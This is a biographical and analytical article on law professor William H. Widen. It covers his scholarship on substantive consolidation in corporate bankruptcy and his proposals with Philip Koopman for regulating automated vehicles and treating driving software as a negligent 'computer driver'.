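# William H. Widen: from corporate finance law to liability for automated vehicles

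## Career in finance law and research on corporate bankruptcy

William H. Widen is a professor at the University of Miami School of Law who studies who should be liable when a car's software causes a crash. They spent seventeen years in corporate finance at a New York law firm, and as an academic they first wrote on lending and bankruptcy. Since about 2021 their main subject has been automated vehicles. Widen and Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, proposed that courts treat driving software as a "computer driver", a legal fiction that lets a court ask whether the software drove negligently. In 2023 Widen spoke at a conference in Vienna on whether regulation hinders or helps automated driving. The conference dealt with liability for the mistakes of highly automated vehicles, and Mercedes-Benz, the robotaxi company Cruise and German traffic authorities also took part,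 according to the University of Miami's *Professor William Widen Participates in International Conference on Autonomous Vehicles* (2023).

An automated vehicle has a computer that can do all the driving, with or without a human on board as backup. A crash involving one can raise questions of negligence and product liability. Negligence, the usual ground for suing a human driver, is the failure to take the care that a person of ordinary prudence would have taken in the same circumstances. Product liability makes a manufacturer or seller liable for harm caused by a defect in a product. When software drives, there may be no human driver to sue for negligence, and a product liability claim requires proof of a defect.

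According to University of Miami notices, Widen graduated cum laude from Harvard Law School in 1983, served as an editor of the *Harvard Law Review* and clerked for Levin Campbell, then chief judge of the First Circuit, the federal appeals court for most of New England. Widen practised at Cravath, Swaine & Moore in New York from 1984 to 2001, becoming a partner in 1991. They specialized in asset-backed finance and in syndicated lending, in which many banks each fund part of one large loan. In 1987 they represented the lead lender and drafted the documents for a $2.4 billion credit to buy the conglomerate Kidde. Widen considers that deal the start of modern syndicated lending. After leaving Cravath, they moved to Miami, where they teach contracts and commercial law.

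### Pooling a corporate group: the Owens Corning case

Most of these details of practice come from the author's notes to Widen (2007), *Corporate Form and Substantive Consolidation*, the main work of his first academic period. The article deals with a problem that arises when related companies go bankrupt together. Ordinarily, each company's creditors can collect only from that company's assets. Under substantive consolidation, a court can pool the companies' assets and debts and cancel what they owe one another, so that creditors of a rich subsidiary share with creditors of a poor one. Widen called this the most important doctrine in corporate reorganization, and also a mess.

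Their leading example was Owens Corning, the building-materials group. In 1997 it borrowed $2 billion without collateral from a syndicate of banks to buy another company. Asbestos claims were already mounting and its credit rating was poor, so the banks asked for guarantees from its American subsidiaries with assets above $30 million. The parent and seventeen subsidiaries filed for bankruptcy in October 2000. The companies and a group of creditors then proposed a plan that would treat the companies as one for voting and payment and cancel the guarantees.

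Widen illustrated the stakes with simplified figures. In his example, a parent company owns assets of $980 million, two large subsidiaries own $1 billion each and a small one owns $20 million. The parent owes $2 billion to banks and $4 billion to noteholders, and the two large subsidiaries have guaranteed the bank debt. If the companies are treated separately, the two large subsidiaries pay the banks in full, and the noteholders share the remaining $1 billion. If the companies are pooled, they have $3 billion of assets and $6 billion of debt, so every creditor receives fifty cents on the dollar. The banks recover $1 billion instead of $2 billion, and the noteholders recover $2 billion instead of $1 billion. In the real case, by Widen's account, about $1 billion depended on the ruling.

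In 2004 District Judge John Fullam ordered the pooling. He found that headquarters ran the group as a single business, that untangling its accounts would be very hard, and that the banks had not relied on the credit of any particular subsidiary. A year later the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed the order. Judge Ambro (2005), in *In re Owens Corning*, called consolidation a "last-resort remedy" and said it was being used here as a ploy to strip one group of creditors of its rights and give others a windfall. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2006.

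### How rare is the remedy?

Ambro was repeating what almost every court had said, that consolidation should be exceptional. Widen counted how often it came up in the 21 largest corporate bankruptcy filings of 2000 to 2004, ranked by assets in a database that Lynn LoPucki keeps at the University of California, Los Angeles. In 11 of them, a court had imposed consolidation, a plan had proposed it or the parties had settled a dispute over it. Those 11 included eight of the ten largest filings. The American Bankruptcy Institute, a professional and research body, gave Widen $22,000 to extend the work, which it announced in *ABI Endowment to Fund Study of the Prevalence of Substantive Consolidation* (2006). The institute's law review published the preliminary results in 2006 and a fuller report, covering filings to 2005, in 2008.

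"Over half" is therefore a narrow majority of a small sample, and would not have been a majority with one case fewer. The count also includes proposals and settlements as well as orders, and most of the use came in plans that the creditors had negotiated. Widen's answer to this last point was that a bankruptcy judge must decide whether a deal is reasonable in light of the law, so creditors bargain over what a court might do. In the Enron bankruptcy, they settled by paying 30% of each claim as if the companies had been pooled and the rest as if they had not. This is good evidence that the threat of consolidation shapes large bankruptcies, but weaker evidence that judges would often order it against a determined objector, which was the situation in Owens Corning.

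Widen explains why the conditions for pooling are so common by starting from the economist Ronald Coase, who argued in 1937 that a firm grows as long as doing a thing inside costs less than buying it on the market. A company that wants to stop buying from a supplier often acquires the supplier's shares. Once it owns them, it has little reason to pay for a second independent board, a second treasury or carefully minuted meetings with its own subsidiary. Yet judges look for these economies when they decide whether a subsidiary is a mere instrument of its parent. A 1940 decision, *Fish v. East*, lists ten such signs, including shared directors, finance from the parent and neglect of formalities. Widen observed that a manager could use the same list as a guide to cutting costs. Widen had seen the results in practice at large and apparently well-run companies, where parents could not name all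 their subsidiaries and lists of officers included people who had retired or died.

This led Widen to a more general account of the corporate form, built on work by the legal scholars Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman, in which a corporation has three functions. It separates one pool of assets and creditors from another, which Hansmann and Kraakman call asset partitioning. It has a board, officers and bylaws through which it can act as an artificial person. It also collects many assets under one name, so that a buyer can acquire them all by buying the shares, much like moving a computer folder instead of each file in it. Inside a corporate group, the second function is dormant because the parent decides everything, but the third may still work well. Widen therefore considers an inactive board no reason in itself to pool assets, though records so bad that nobody can tell which company owns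 what may be a very good reason.

The distinction matters in practice for securitization, in which a business moves assets such as customer debts into a special company and borrows against them there. Investors lend at low interest rates on the understanding that the parent's bankruptcy will not reach those assets. To protect that separation, businesses pay for separate letterhead, a separate telephone line and sublet office space for a company that exists mostly on paper. At Cravath, Widen had been one of the main drafters of the legal opinions assuring rating agencies that the separation would hold, and the drafters thought the separate letterhead was a waste of money.

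In the 1970s the law professor Jonathan Landers proposed making pooling the normal rule for corporate groups, on the premise that they operate as single businesses. Richard Posner, later a federal judge, objected that informed borrowers and lenders would prefer separate companies. Widen sided with Posner, although his own count seems to support Landers, since parties so often bargained their way out of the existing rule. He did so only because nobody had measured whether a new rule would cost less overall, and the negotiated plans varied too much for one universal rule to match them.

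### Three grounds for consolidation

What Widen proposed instead was to keep separate companies as the starting point and allow pooling on any of three grounds.

The first ground for pooling is that it can save the cost of working out separate accounts. In Widen's example, three companies have assets of $750, $500 and $250, and each owes $1,000 to a different lender. Pooling the assets pays every lender $500, so the first lender loses $250 and the third gains $250. But if separate accounts would cost $250 per company, the lenders would receive $500, $250 and nothing without pooling. Pooling would still pay them $500 each, since it avoids that cost. Two lenders gain and none loses, so a court may order it. A court may also order pooling where separate accounts are impossible to reconstruct. Where some creditors would lose but the savings are large enough for the winners to compensate them,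 Widen would let the parties negotiate the compensation, and a court could then approve the deal. Pooling that only transfers money from one group of creditors to another does not qualify. Widen acknowledged the difficulty that a court can be sure of the saving only after someone has spent the money to work out the separate accounts.

They suggested partial consolidation for the middle cases. If accountants cannot say which company owns $100 million, the court could distribute that amount as if the group were one company and distribute the rest company by company. Widen knew of no court that had done this in a contested case.

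The second ground requires a creditor to show a wrong, such as having been misled about which assets were available to repay a loan, and to show that the blurring of the companies contributed to it. A smaller payout alone does not count as a wrong. The court must also avoid wronging another creditor who reasonably relied on the companies being separate. Outside bankruptcy, courts sometimes "pierce the corporate veil", making shareholders pay a company's debts because they abused the corporate form. Widen thought bankruptcy judges had borrowed the list of warning signs from these cases but forgotten the requirement of harm.

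The third ground, guarantees between companies in the same group, was new. In a simple example of the problem, a parent and its subsidiary each hold assets of 100. The parent owes 100 to a bank and 100 to its suppliers. The subsidiary owes 100 to its own suppliers and has guaranteed the parent's bank loan. This example leaves out any claim for reimbursement between the two companies.

| | Bank | Parent's suppliers | Subsidiary's suppliers |
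|---|---|---|---|
| Separate companies, no guarantee | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Separate companies, with guarantee | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Pooled | about 67 | about 67 | about 67 |

With the guarantee, the bank files a claim for 100 against each company. Each company's suppliers are also owed 100, so the bank takes half of each company's assets and recovers its full 100, while the suppliers recover half of what they are owed. Widen calls this the "squeeze down effect". One loan counts as a full claim in several bankruptcies, which reduces the recovery of creditors who have a claim in only one. Pooling removes the duplicate claim and spreads 200 of assets over 300 of debt.

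The effect grows with the number of guarantees. In Widen's example, six companies hold $50 each. A syndicate has lent $500, guaranteed by all six, and five of the companies each owe $100 to other creditors. The syndicate collects about $258 and the other creditors together collect about $42. If the business had been a single company, every creditor would have received thirty cents on the dollar. Widen compared the guarantees to a mortgage that nobody has to register. A bank that takes collateral must normally give public notice, but a small supplier has no systematic way to learn of the guarantees, and an accident victim never had the chance to bargain.

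To show that this was more than a judge's sympathy, Widen pointed to older rules for creditors who can draw on two sources of payment when their rivals can draw on only one. Under "marshaling", for instance, a court of equity may require a lender with mortgages on two properties to collect first from the one that a junior lender cannot reach. But the illustration above also shows a limit of the remedy. The guarantee cost the subsidiary's suppliers 50, and pooling returns only about 17 of it, while the parent's suppliers, who lost nothing by the guarantee, gain just as much. This happens because pooling removes the boundary between the companies along with the double claim, and the creditors harmed by one are not always those harmed by the other.

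### The lenders' case

The Third Circuit started from the bargain the banks had made. Ambro wrote that the guarantees were a condition of the loan and that the loan agreement contained promises meant to keep the companies separate. The subsidiaries had to keep their own books and could not merge into the parent. The companies had kept records, two of the group's officers testified that the subsidiaries' accounts were accurate in all material respects, and auditors had resolved most of the discrepancies. On this view, the banks had paid for a direct claim on particular companies, and cancelling it would rewrite the contract to benefit people who had bargained for less. projectfinance.law's *Are subsidiaries really bankruptcy remote?* described the court's test as the most stringent in use.

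Widen, who had drafted such agreements, replied that lenders take guarantees from a whole group defensively, so that no creditor of a subsidiary can get ahead of them, and then watch the group's combined accounts. A lender who wants priority in one subsidiary, Widen argued, forbids it to merge or dissolve, or takes a pledge of its shares. The Owens Corning agreement did not go that far, since only the parent had an unconditional duty to stay in existence, and a subsidiary could be wound up into it if the group as a whole suffered no material harm. The court treated the $30 million threshold as a sign of reliance on particular companies, but to Widen it seemed a convenience that spared managers from tracking every minor subsidiary. Widen also said that before 2005 market participants took guarantees as such a strong reason to expect pooling that no competent lawyer would have given an opinion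 ruling it out.

The dispute over merger is hard to settle. Ambro read the clause as forbidding a subsidiary to merge into the parent, Widen read it as allowing that, and an earlier judge in the case had found it potentially ambiguous. The point about dissolution is stronger because it rests on a plain exception in the text. Still, a right that a borrower can remove stays in force until the borrower removes it, and both the subsidiaries and the guarantees were in place on the day of the filing. Widen attributed this to the banks' luck, but a court that enforces contracts as written need not consider how the banks got their advantage. Widen's claim about what the market believed comes largely from their own experience, and they conceded that the syndicate's managers had testified that guarantees naturally create possible priorities.

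Widen's first two grounds could not easily have saved the order either. Widen accepted that full pooling in Owens Corning moved far more money than it saved in accounting, and a finding that the noteholders had been misled would have needed more evidence. Widen relied on the third ground to conclude that Fullam had been right, but acknowledged that existing case law did not extend to it.

Widen also answered a constitutional objection based on *Grupo Mexicano* (1999), in which the Supreme Court limited the equitable remedies of federal courts to the kinds that the English Court of Chancery gave in 1789, unless Congress has granted more. He relied partly on the Bankruptcy Code, whose 1978 definition of a "claim" includes equitable rights, and partly on a Chancery dispute of the 1670s over the debts of the Woodmongers' company. The Lord Chancellor, Lord Nottingham, thought it fair to merge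 two trusts with the company and share the proceeds, though he did not order it. This is a weak precedent because it is only a favourable remark about trusts, made when companies could not own subsidiaries.

Courts have continued to use the remedy. In 2017, Texas bankruptcy judge Jernigan approved a plan in *In re ADPT DFW Holdings, LLC* that pooled a group of companies over an objection. Scholars now debate whether lenders should be able to keep key assets out of a bankruptcy by placing them in separate companies. Douglas Baird and Anthony Casey suggested in 2013 that a limited right of this kind could discipline borrowers and reduce the risk that negotiations fail. Their example was the Los Angeles Dodgers, whose team and stadium went into bankruptcy while the company that owned the parking lots stayed out. In *Corporate Governance, Bankruptcy Waivers, and Consolidation in Bankruptcy*,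 Bussel (2020) argued against such exits because they benefit the creditor who leaves at the expense of those who remain, and said courts should look at how a business actually operates. Bussel cited Widen's article and the 2008 report as exceptions to a literature that defers too readily to corporate formalities.

Widen's other writing of the period covered similar themes. *Lord of the Liens* (2004), in the *Cardozo Law Review*, examined how syndicated lenders use guarantees and collateral and how such loans could be arranged more cheaply. *Spectres of Law & Economics*, published the same year in the *Michigan Law Review*, discussed how hard it is to know whether a legal rule is efficient for society as a whole. Widen cited it in 2007 to explain why they would not back either Landers or Posner on efficiency grounds without data.

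## The turn to automated vehicles: trust, standards and who bears the risk

Widen has called their move into automated vehicles "fairly accidental". In an interview from about spring 2022 on Tech Refactored, a University of Nebraska podcast, Widen said it began the previous June, when the university's head of computing asked for ideas for an ethics module for engineering students. Widen, who has a philosophy degree from Stanford, recommended a practical modern problem rather than a syllabus of Plato and Aristotle. They considered privacy, then settled on automated vehicles.

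By 1 September 2021, Widen had published a commentary on automated vehicles in JURIST, a legal news site. *Autonomous Vehicles, COVID Vaccines & The Narrative of Exceptions* (2021) compares the industry's appeals for speed with the approval of Covid vaccines. His first joint essay with Koopman followed on 27 September. Koopman (2021) wrote on his blog that he had "teamed up with William Widen" but did not explain how they met.

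By then Koopman had worked on self-driving vehicle safety for 25 years, studying how automated systems break and how to monitor them while they run. He was also the principal technical contributor to UL 4600, a 2020 safety standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision, according to the panel notes to *Ethics, Safety, and Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman, Kuipers and colleagues, 2021), a roundtable that included Widen.

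### Tesla and the "Level 2 loophole"

The first joint essay was about a classification. SAE J3016, published by the engineering body SAE, sorts driving automation into six levels.

| Level | What the computer does | What the human does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No sustained driving | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest and watches the road |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road and steps in at any time |
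| 3 | Drives fully in limited conditions | Takes over when the system asks |
| 4 | Drives fully in limited conditions and can bring the car to a safe stop | Need not intervene within those conditions |
| 5 | Drives fully on any road in any conditions | Need not intervene |

States that regulate automated vehicles usually start at Level 3, and each company assigns its own vehicles' level. Widen and Koopman call this the "Level 2 loophole". In 2021 Tesla was letting about 2,000 selected customers try a beta version of its "Full Self-Driving" feature on public roads. Tesla treated the feature as Level 2, which kept it outside California's permit system.

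In *Do Tesla FSD Beta Releases Violate Public Road Testing Regulations?* (JURIST, 2021), Widen and Koopman applied the J3016 rule that a feature's level follows its design intent. Under that rule, a prototype meant to reach Level 4 counts as Level 4 even while a test driver supervises it, and even if it drives badly. Tesla had described a system designed to make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat", so they concluded that the feature was Level 4, or at least Level 3.

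If so, Tesla had a problem in California, where only a manufacturer's employees, contractors or designees may test such vehicles. Customers driving their own cars did not seem to qualify. The beta programme was therefore a deployment, which needs a different permit, and Tesla did not appear to have applied for one. Widen and Koopman (2021) set out the fuller argument in *Autonomous Vehicle Regulation, Does Tesla's Full Self-Driving Beta Release Comply with Law?*, a working paper on SSRN.

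The argument is weakest on the evidence of intent. Tesla also wrote that unsupervised use would depend on far better reliability and on regulators' approval, and it told California in December 2020 that the version for the general public would be Level 2. The authors' classification holds only if the beta was an early version of a car meant to drive alone, rather than a supervised product in its own right. Tesla's marketing supports this classification, but when a law depends on a manufacturer's intent, most of the evidence has to come from the manufacturer. That is a reason to stop using the levels in law altogether, as Widen and Koopman later proposed.

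### Separating tests from products

J3016 defines terms and is explicitly not a safety standard, as Koopman stressed in a blog post, *Regulating Automated Vehicles with Human Drivers* (2021). For instance, a car can meet the Level 2 definition without checking that its driver is paying attention.

Widen and Koopman would instead ask whether a vehicle is a finished product or a test platform. Ordinary vehicle regulation would cover finished driver-assistance features. Test platforms would follow SAE J3018, the industry guidance on road testing with a human safety driver, whatever automation level the company claimed. Koopman writes in his *Automated Vehicle Regulatory Launch Page* (2021) that J3018 concerns the driver's capability, not the automation's. A regulator could therefore check a tester's training and conduct without first deciding how capable the software is. For vehicles with no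 human monitoring safety, Koopman points to UL 4600 and the international standards ISO 26262 and ISO 21448.

A company could still call an unfinished system a product, but it would then be selling that system under the ordinary rules on defects and recalls, which is less attractive than an exemption.

SAE heavily revised J3018 after an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, when the safety driver failed to prevent the crash. Koopman described this history in a 2024 episode of the Center for Auto Safety's podcast, *Part 2 with Philip Koopman and William H. Widen*. By then he had developed the distinction into four modes: testing, "conventional" (a human steers), "supervisory" (the car steers but a human remains partly responsible for safety) and "autonomous" (no human is responsible for driving). The supervisory mode merges Levels 2 and 3, and Koopman considers the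 boundary between them arbitrary for consumers and regulators.

### Trust without compliance

Widen and Koopman (2022), in *Autonomous Vehicle Regulation & Trust*, published in the *UCLA Journal of Law & Technology*, extended the criticism from Tesla to the industry. A version had been on SSRN since 2021. They argue that companies seek the public's trust so that they can manage testing and deployment themselves, without interference from regulators. They then assess whether the companies' conduct merits that trust, using common sense and three published guides to ethical technology, including the engineering standard IEEE 7000. They find practices that destroy trust, and conclude that the public should take neither the industry's appeals for trust nor its promised benefits at face value.

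Widen gave several examples in the Tech Refactored interview. Companies lobbied for state laws that stop cities from making their own rules, with support from rural legislators whose districts would see little testing. They favoured low insurance requirements while assuring everyone that there should be few losses. They would not say how safe a vehicle had to be before they deployed it widely.

They also wanted to test with nobody at the wheel, which Widen attributed to marketing. If the software fails with a trained safety driver on board, engineers still learn of the failure and the driver may prevent the crash. Widen thought that removing the driver adds almost no information but impresses investors. His argument is persuasive for the driving software if the safety driver is alert, which the Tempe crash showed cannot be assumed. It is less persuasive for things that exist only in an empty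 car, such as remote assistance to a stranded vehicle.

Widen also objected to the industry's often repeated claim that human error causes 94% of crashes. He said that a human might have avoided the crash in those cases, which is different from having caused it. Automation also introduces machine errors as it removes human ones, and nobody then knew how frequent those machine errors would be. Koopman's team had found, for example, that a common computer vision system repeatedly failed to detect people in yellow high-visibility clothing.

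The most direct charge is that companies ignore standards their own engineers helped write. Koopman (2022), in *Trust & Governance for Autonomous Vehicle Deployment*, said that with few exceptions companies do not follow industry safety standards and are not required to. In the Center for Auto Safety's *Part 1 with Philip Koopman and William H. Widen* (2024), Koopman and Widen could name only one company, Argo AI, that had committed to J3018. It had obtained outside certification and had since closed.

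In the UCLA article, they asked the industry to be less adversarial, starting with compliance. An earlier abstract, *Autonomous Vehicle Regulation and Trust*, suggested negotiated rulemaking, in which an agency drafts a rule with the people it will affect. Widen's own measures for earning trust were a safety driver in every test, insurance of $10 million or $15 million, and clear legal responsibility for crashes, which the later liability proposal addressed.

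### The case for flexibility

The industry's argument starts from existing road deaths. In *A letter to regulators*, written for the self-driving company Aurora, Beuse (2021) called tens of thousands of road deaths a year unacceptable and asked for rules that put safety first, favour no particular technology and treat all developers alike. Aurora has also said that it works with several standards bodies because it expects no single standard to cover every aspect of self-driving safety.

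The legal scholar Marchant (2025), in *Swords and Shields*, gave a fuller defence of relying on private standards. Technology changes faster than regulators can write rules, and much of the expertise is in industry. Federal vehicle safety standards must rest on objective, repeatable tests, and a developer could easily design a car to pass a known test, while the real danger lies in situations missing from the software's training data. The federal road safety agency, NHTSA, warned in 2020 that a premature standard could create a false sense of security. Committees of engineers can revise private standards more quickly, and these standards can apply across borders.

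This is a good argument against writing detailed federal performance tests now, but a poor answer to Widen and Koopman, who mainly want companies to follow standards that engineers have already written and that Koopman describes as flexible. Marchant concedes that manufacturers lack incentives to commit to those standards. A harder question is what happens once a voluntary standard becomes compulsory. Industry engineers sit on the committees that write these standards, and they may write a more cautious document if it will bind their employers.

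In *Federal Action Is Needed to Maintain Trust in Automated Vehicle Technology*, Widen and Koopman (2023) called on Congress to correct the problem. Axios' *How safe is safe enough?* (2025) still described automated vehicle companies as essentially self-regulated. The argument over disclosure continued with the Progressive Policy Institute's *Building Trust Through Transparency* (2026), which proposed a public dashboard of crash rates and a detailed database for regulators and researchers.

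### Testing laws and people on low incomes

Widen wrote two articles on his own about who pays while the technology develops. In *Highly Automated Vehicles & Discrimination Against Low-Income Persons*, written for a University of North Carolina law journal, Widen (2022) argued that American law reform often favours narrow business interests through what it omits. For example, a state may permit testing on public roads without requiring reasonable insurance.

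Widen explained in the Tech Refactored interview why such gaps harm the poor most. Poor people are more likely to be on foot or on a bicycle when a vehicle hits them. They or their families may be less able to sue, and if they do, damages for lost earnings are lower because they earned less. A crash in a poor district may therefore cost a company less than the same crash in a rich one. Widen wanted cities to be able to require a company to submit a plan of where and when it would test and explain why the choice was fair. State laws that override local rules prevent this, a problem he also discussed in the University of Miami's *Professor William Widen Discusses His Paper on Latest Episode of The Explainer* (2023).

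On this reasoning, a company could save money by testing in poor areas. Widen worried that companies might be doing this, but gave no count of test miles by neighbourhood. He also accepted that driverless taxi fleets could help people who cannot afford a car, if fares were reasonable.

Widen's complaint about insurance is easier to check. He compared a federal estimate of about $11 million for the value of a human life with required cover of $5 million in some places and $1 million or less in others. Smith (2026), a legislative analyst, found that 38 states now have specific rules on liability cover for automated vehicles and that none sets a minimum above $10 million, so even the highest minimum is below the federal estimate. An insurance minimum does not limit what a court can award, so the gap matters less when a company is rich enough to pay the difference than when it is a start-up that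 has run out of money.

### Moral hazard and the "AV problem"

Widen's *Automated Vehicles, Moral Hazards & The "AV Problem"* (2023) appeared in the *Notre Dame Journal on Emerging Technologies*, though he had a working paper on the topic by 2021. The "AV problem" is how to know when automated vehicles are safe enough to deploy in large numbers. Moral hazard usually means that people take more risk when someone else will bear the loss. Widen applied the idea to company managers, whose need for money may cloud their judgement about deployment while other road users bear the danger. The Regulatory Review's *Innovation, Safety, and Self-Driving* (2022) summarized Widen's account of the pressure on companies to expand production before they have evidence that the vehicles are safe enough.

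Widen drew on their experience of corporate law in discussing the registration statement that Aurora filed with the US securities regulator when it was going public. They told Koopman and colleagues that the statement left open the central question of whether a company would wait until it was confident that its software drove more safely than humans, or deploy less safe software in the hope of improving it. Widen called the second approach a "losses now, gains later" justification that looked like using people on the highways as guinea pigs. They wanted corporate procedures to protect the decision from financial pressure, and doubted that an individual engineer could do much by whistleblowing.

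The utilitarian objection is that caution also causes deaths. Suppose that human drivers in a city kill 100 people a year, and that software could replace all of those drivers. If released now, the software would kill 110 people a year for two years and then, having improved with experience on the road, 50 a year. That makes 320 deaths over four years, compared with 400 if human drivers were kept for those four years while the software was proved safe. Early release would cause 20 extra deaths in the first two years but save 80 lives overall, so a rule that protects present road users sacrifices a larger number of future ones.

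Widen's moral reply, given to the roundtable, is that some personal rights may not be overridden by adding up benefits, which is why a doctor may not kill one patient to save five others with the organs. Widen also made a practical argument in JURIST, that nobody had an agreed basis for estimating the trade-off. Covid vaccines had been through trials and been judged by a regulator with standards, while self-driving cars had been through neither process. There were also proven ways to save lives immediately, such as lower speed limits.

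The point about safety drivers may be the better answer. If the software could learn as much in two years of supervised testing, without adding to the deaths, the four-year total in the example would fall to 300, fewer than with early release. But Koopman said at the same roundtable that proving life-critical reliability takes tens of millions of hours on the road. A thousand test cars, each driven 2,000 hours a year, would need five years to reach even ten million. In the example, waiting that long would lead to 130 more deaths than releasing the software at once. The objection therefore remains strong where proof is slow and the early risk is small, though a company in that position can only guess how small the risk is.

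The law already allows some extra risk to present road users. Newly licensed teenagers crash more often than experienced drivers, and they gain experience by driving among everyone else. A ban on any extra risk would keep them off the road too. Widen's case is stronger as a demand that companies disclose the risk they impose, reduce it where they can and insure against the rest.

In the 2022 interview, Widen said there was no way to know whether automated vehicles were safer than human drivers, and he suspected they were not. Marchant cites a later analysis, done with the insurer Swiss Re, of 25 million miles driven by Waymo's robotaxis, which found 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for human drivers. This greatly weakens Widen's suspicion for Waymo in the places where it operated. Regulators cannot use it to judge whether another company's software is ready, and Koopman and Widen reject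 a fall in total harm as the only test of safety.

The University of Miami has supported this research with a Provost Research Award, which covers salary and research costs, for a project called "Responsible Regulation of Automated Vehicles and Corporate Governance". It is unclear which publications the award supported. Widen's more recent work includes an article with Marilyn Wolf, director of Nebraska's School of Computing in 2021. University of Miami's *Professor William Widen co-authors journal article on automated vehicles* (2025) described the article's subject as the legal consequences that manufacturers should consider when designing a vehicle to carry intoxicated people.

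## The computer driver: a liability proposal written with Philip Koopman

In May 2023 Widen and Koopman posted three papers on who should pay when an automated vehicle injures someone. Koopman (2023) presented them as a set in *A Liability (Duty of Care) Approach for Automated Vehicles in Three Parts*. Widen and Koopman propose letting an injured person sue the manufacturer for negligent driving by its software, work out when a human in the car shares the blame, and draft both rules in wording a state legislature could adopt.

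In *Winning the Imitation Game*, Widen and Koopman (2023) proposed that legislatures make the "computer driver" a separate legal category. Nobody can sue software or collect money from it, so the manufacturer would be liable for how it drives. A court or jury would compare its driving with the care expected of an attentive and unimpaired human in similar circumstances. Koopman stresses that the standard is a reasonable driver, not an average one. The average includes drunk, exhausted and texting drivers, so software could outperform the average driver and still drive in ways that no court would excuse in a sober person.

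### Why treat software as a driver

Anderson, Brown and Safford point out in *Reshaping Liability and Insurance Rules for Automated Vehicles* that American liability law for car crashes assumes that a human driver made a mistake. When there is no human driver, the obvious remaining route is product liability, but Widen and Koopman think that proving a defect is too burdensome for everyday collisions. On the Center for Auto Safety podcast in 2024, Koopman predicted that the courts would run out of experts, judges and lawyers who understood the technology. Widen said trial lawyers expected people hurt in small accidents to get no compensation.

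Widen and Koopman also want the cost of bad driving to fall on whoever can improve it. An owner cannot repair faulty software. Some owners may neglect to clean the sensors, but Koopman answers that the manufacturer can design the car not to move with dirty sensors, and can pursue an owner who tampers with it. The victim should not have to establish whether the owner or the manufacturer was at fault before being paid.

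The remaining premise concerns the division of authority between the federal government, which regulates vehicle equipment, and the states, which license drivers and write the rules of driving and liability. If software counts only as equipment, authority over driving shifts to the federal government as computers replace human drivers. Classifying the software as a driver preserves the current division. In *Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman*, Koopman (2023) asked Congress to establish a duty of care for computer drivers and then let each state apply its own law. Companies would face different liability rules in different states, as human drivers already do.

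### A car runs a red light

In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, Koopman and Widen (2024) describe a car that runs a red light and kills a pedestrian in a marked crosswalk. The licensed driver who switched on the automation an hour earlier is asleep in a reclining seat that the manufacturer provided for naps.

In a negligence suit under the proposal, the family's lawyer shows that the light was red and that the car hit the pedestrian. Breaking a traffic law without an excuse usually counts as negligence automatically, a rule called negligence per se. The manufacturer can offer an excuse, such as sudden brake failure, or argue that the pedestrian was partly at fault. The lawyer does not have to find out why the software missed the light.

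In a product liability suit, that question may take up most of the case. A camera may have failed, the map may have been wrong, or the training data may have contained too few lights of that kind. The family's experts must examine software and records that the manufacturer holds, and they often must show that a better design was feasible. Suppose this costs $200,000. A family with a $5 million claim can find a lawyer to advance the money, but a cyclist with a $40,000 claim for a broken wrist probably cannot.

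The gap may be narrower for red lights than this suggests, because some courts let a jury infer a defect from an obvious malfunction. It is wider when the software works as designed but drives badly. In another of Koopman and Widen's examples, based on a 2022 robotaxi crash, the software begins a left turn across the path of a speeding car because it predicts that the car will turn off, as the lane marking requires. When the car keeps coming, the robotaxi makes an emergency stop in its lane and they collide. It may be hard to identify a broken part, but a jury could easily decide that a careful driver would have waited.

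The proposal would keep product liability available for cases such as a dangerous design that causes crashes across a whole fleet. Koopman told Congress that when a car runs a red light, product liability should be a last resort and not the only option.

### The human who has to take over

Many cars will need both a computer and a human for years. In *The Awkward Middle for Automated Vehicles*, Widen and Koopman (2023) set out when the human is at fault, using the four modes Koopman had defined.

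| Mode | What the human does | Who answers for negligent driving |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | A trained test driver monitors | The manufacturer |
| Autonomous | Nothing | The manufacturer |
| Supervisory | Monitors or stands by while the computer steers | The manufacturer at first; the human after a handover |
| Conventional | Steers | The human |

In supervisory mode, the duty of care can return to the human when they ignore warnings from the system that monitors their attention or when the computer prompts them to take over. In both cases, the human has ten seconds to regain control before the duty passes, according to Koopman's summary in AutoVision News' *The Moral Crumple Zone*. At 60 miles an hour, a car travels 880 feet in that time, so the software has to keep driving competently for that distance after prompting the human.

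Widen and Koopman (2024), in *Liability Rules for Automated Vehicle*, turned this into statutory language. During the protected part of the handover, the human cannot be at fault as a matter of law, so a jury cannot decide otherwise. In the abstract of the version they first posted, *Liability Rules for Automated Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen (2023) mentioned only contributory negligence. They added comparative fault in the published abstract. Under the strict form of contributory negligence, an injured person with any share of the fault recovers nothing. Comparative fault divides the loss according to each party's percentage of fault, though in some states a person at least half to blame still gets nothing.

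The shield can matter as much to a pedestrian as to the human in the car. Suppose a pedestrian loses $1 million and a jury puts 70% of the blame on an occupant who has $50,000 of insurance and no savings. Where each defendant pays only its own share, the pedestrian collects $300,000 from the manufacturer and $50,000 from the occupant. If the crash happened within the ten seconds and the occupant could not be at fault, the manufacturer would owe the full $1 million.

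Without a grace period, a computer could hand over control just before impact and the human would take the blame. On the podcast, Koopman mentioned reports of Teslas whose Autopilot disengaged less than a second before a crash, though he said there could be innocent technical reasons for that. He and Widen call a human in this position a "moral crumple zone", the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish's term for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails.

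Ten seconds may still be too short. *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* puts the time needed for a thoughtful response to a complex situation at up to tens of seconds, and someone absorbed in a film has to work out what is happening before acting. Koopman says the car must manage the human's attention to suit what the company allows. If the human may watch films, the car must cope with a slow return to driving, and if the human has to react within three seconds, the car must track their gaze. A single fixed period is easier for a court to apply, but it does not adjust to what the company allows.

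Another problem arises when the person has fainted, because after ten seconds the duty passes to someone who can neither respond to warnings nor drive. Widen and Koopman describe the transfer as one of primary responsibility, so a victim could presumably still bring a claim against the manufacturer over how the car treats an unresponsive human. The rules also limit the protection of alert people, who, according to Koopman's summary, must intervene when a person would reasonably know to do so, even if no warning has sounded.

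### Is existing law enough?

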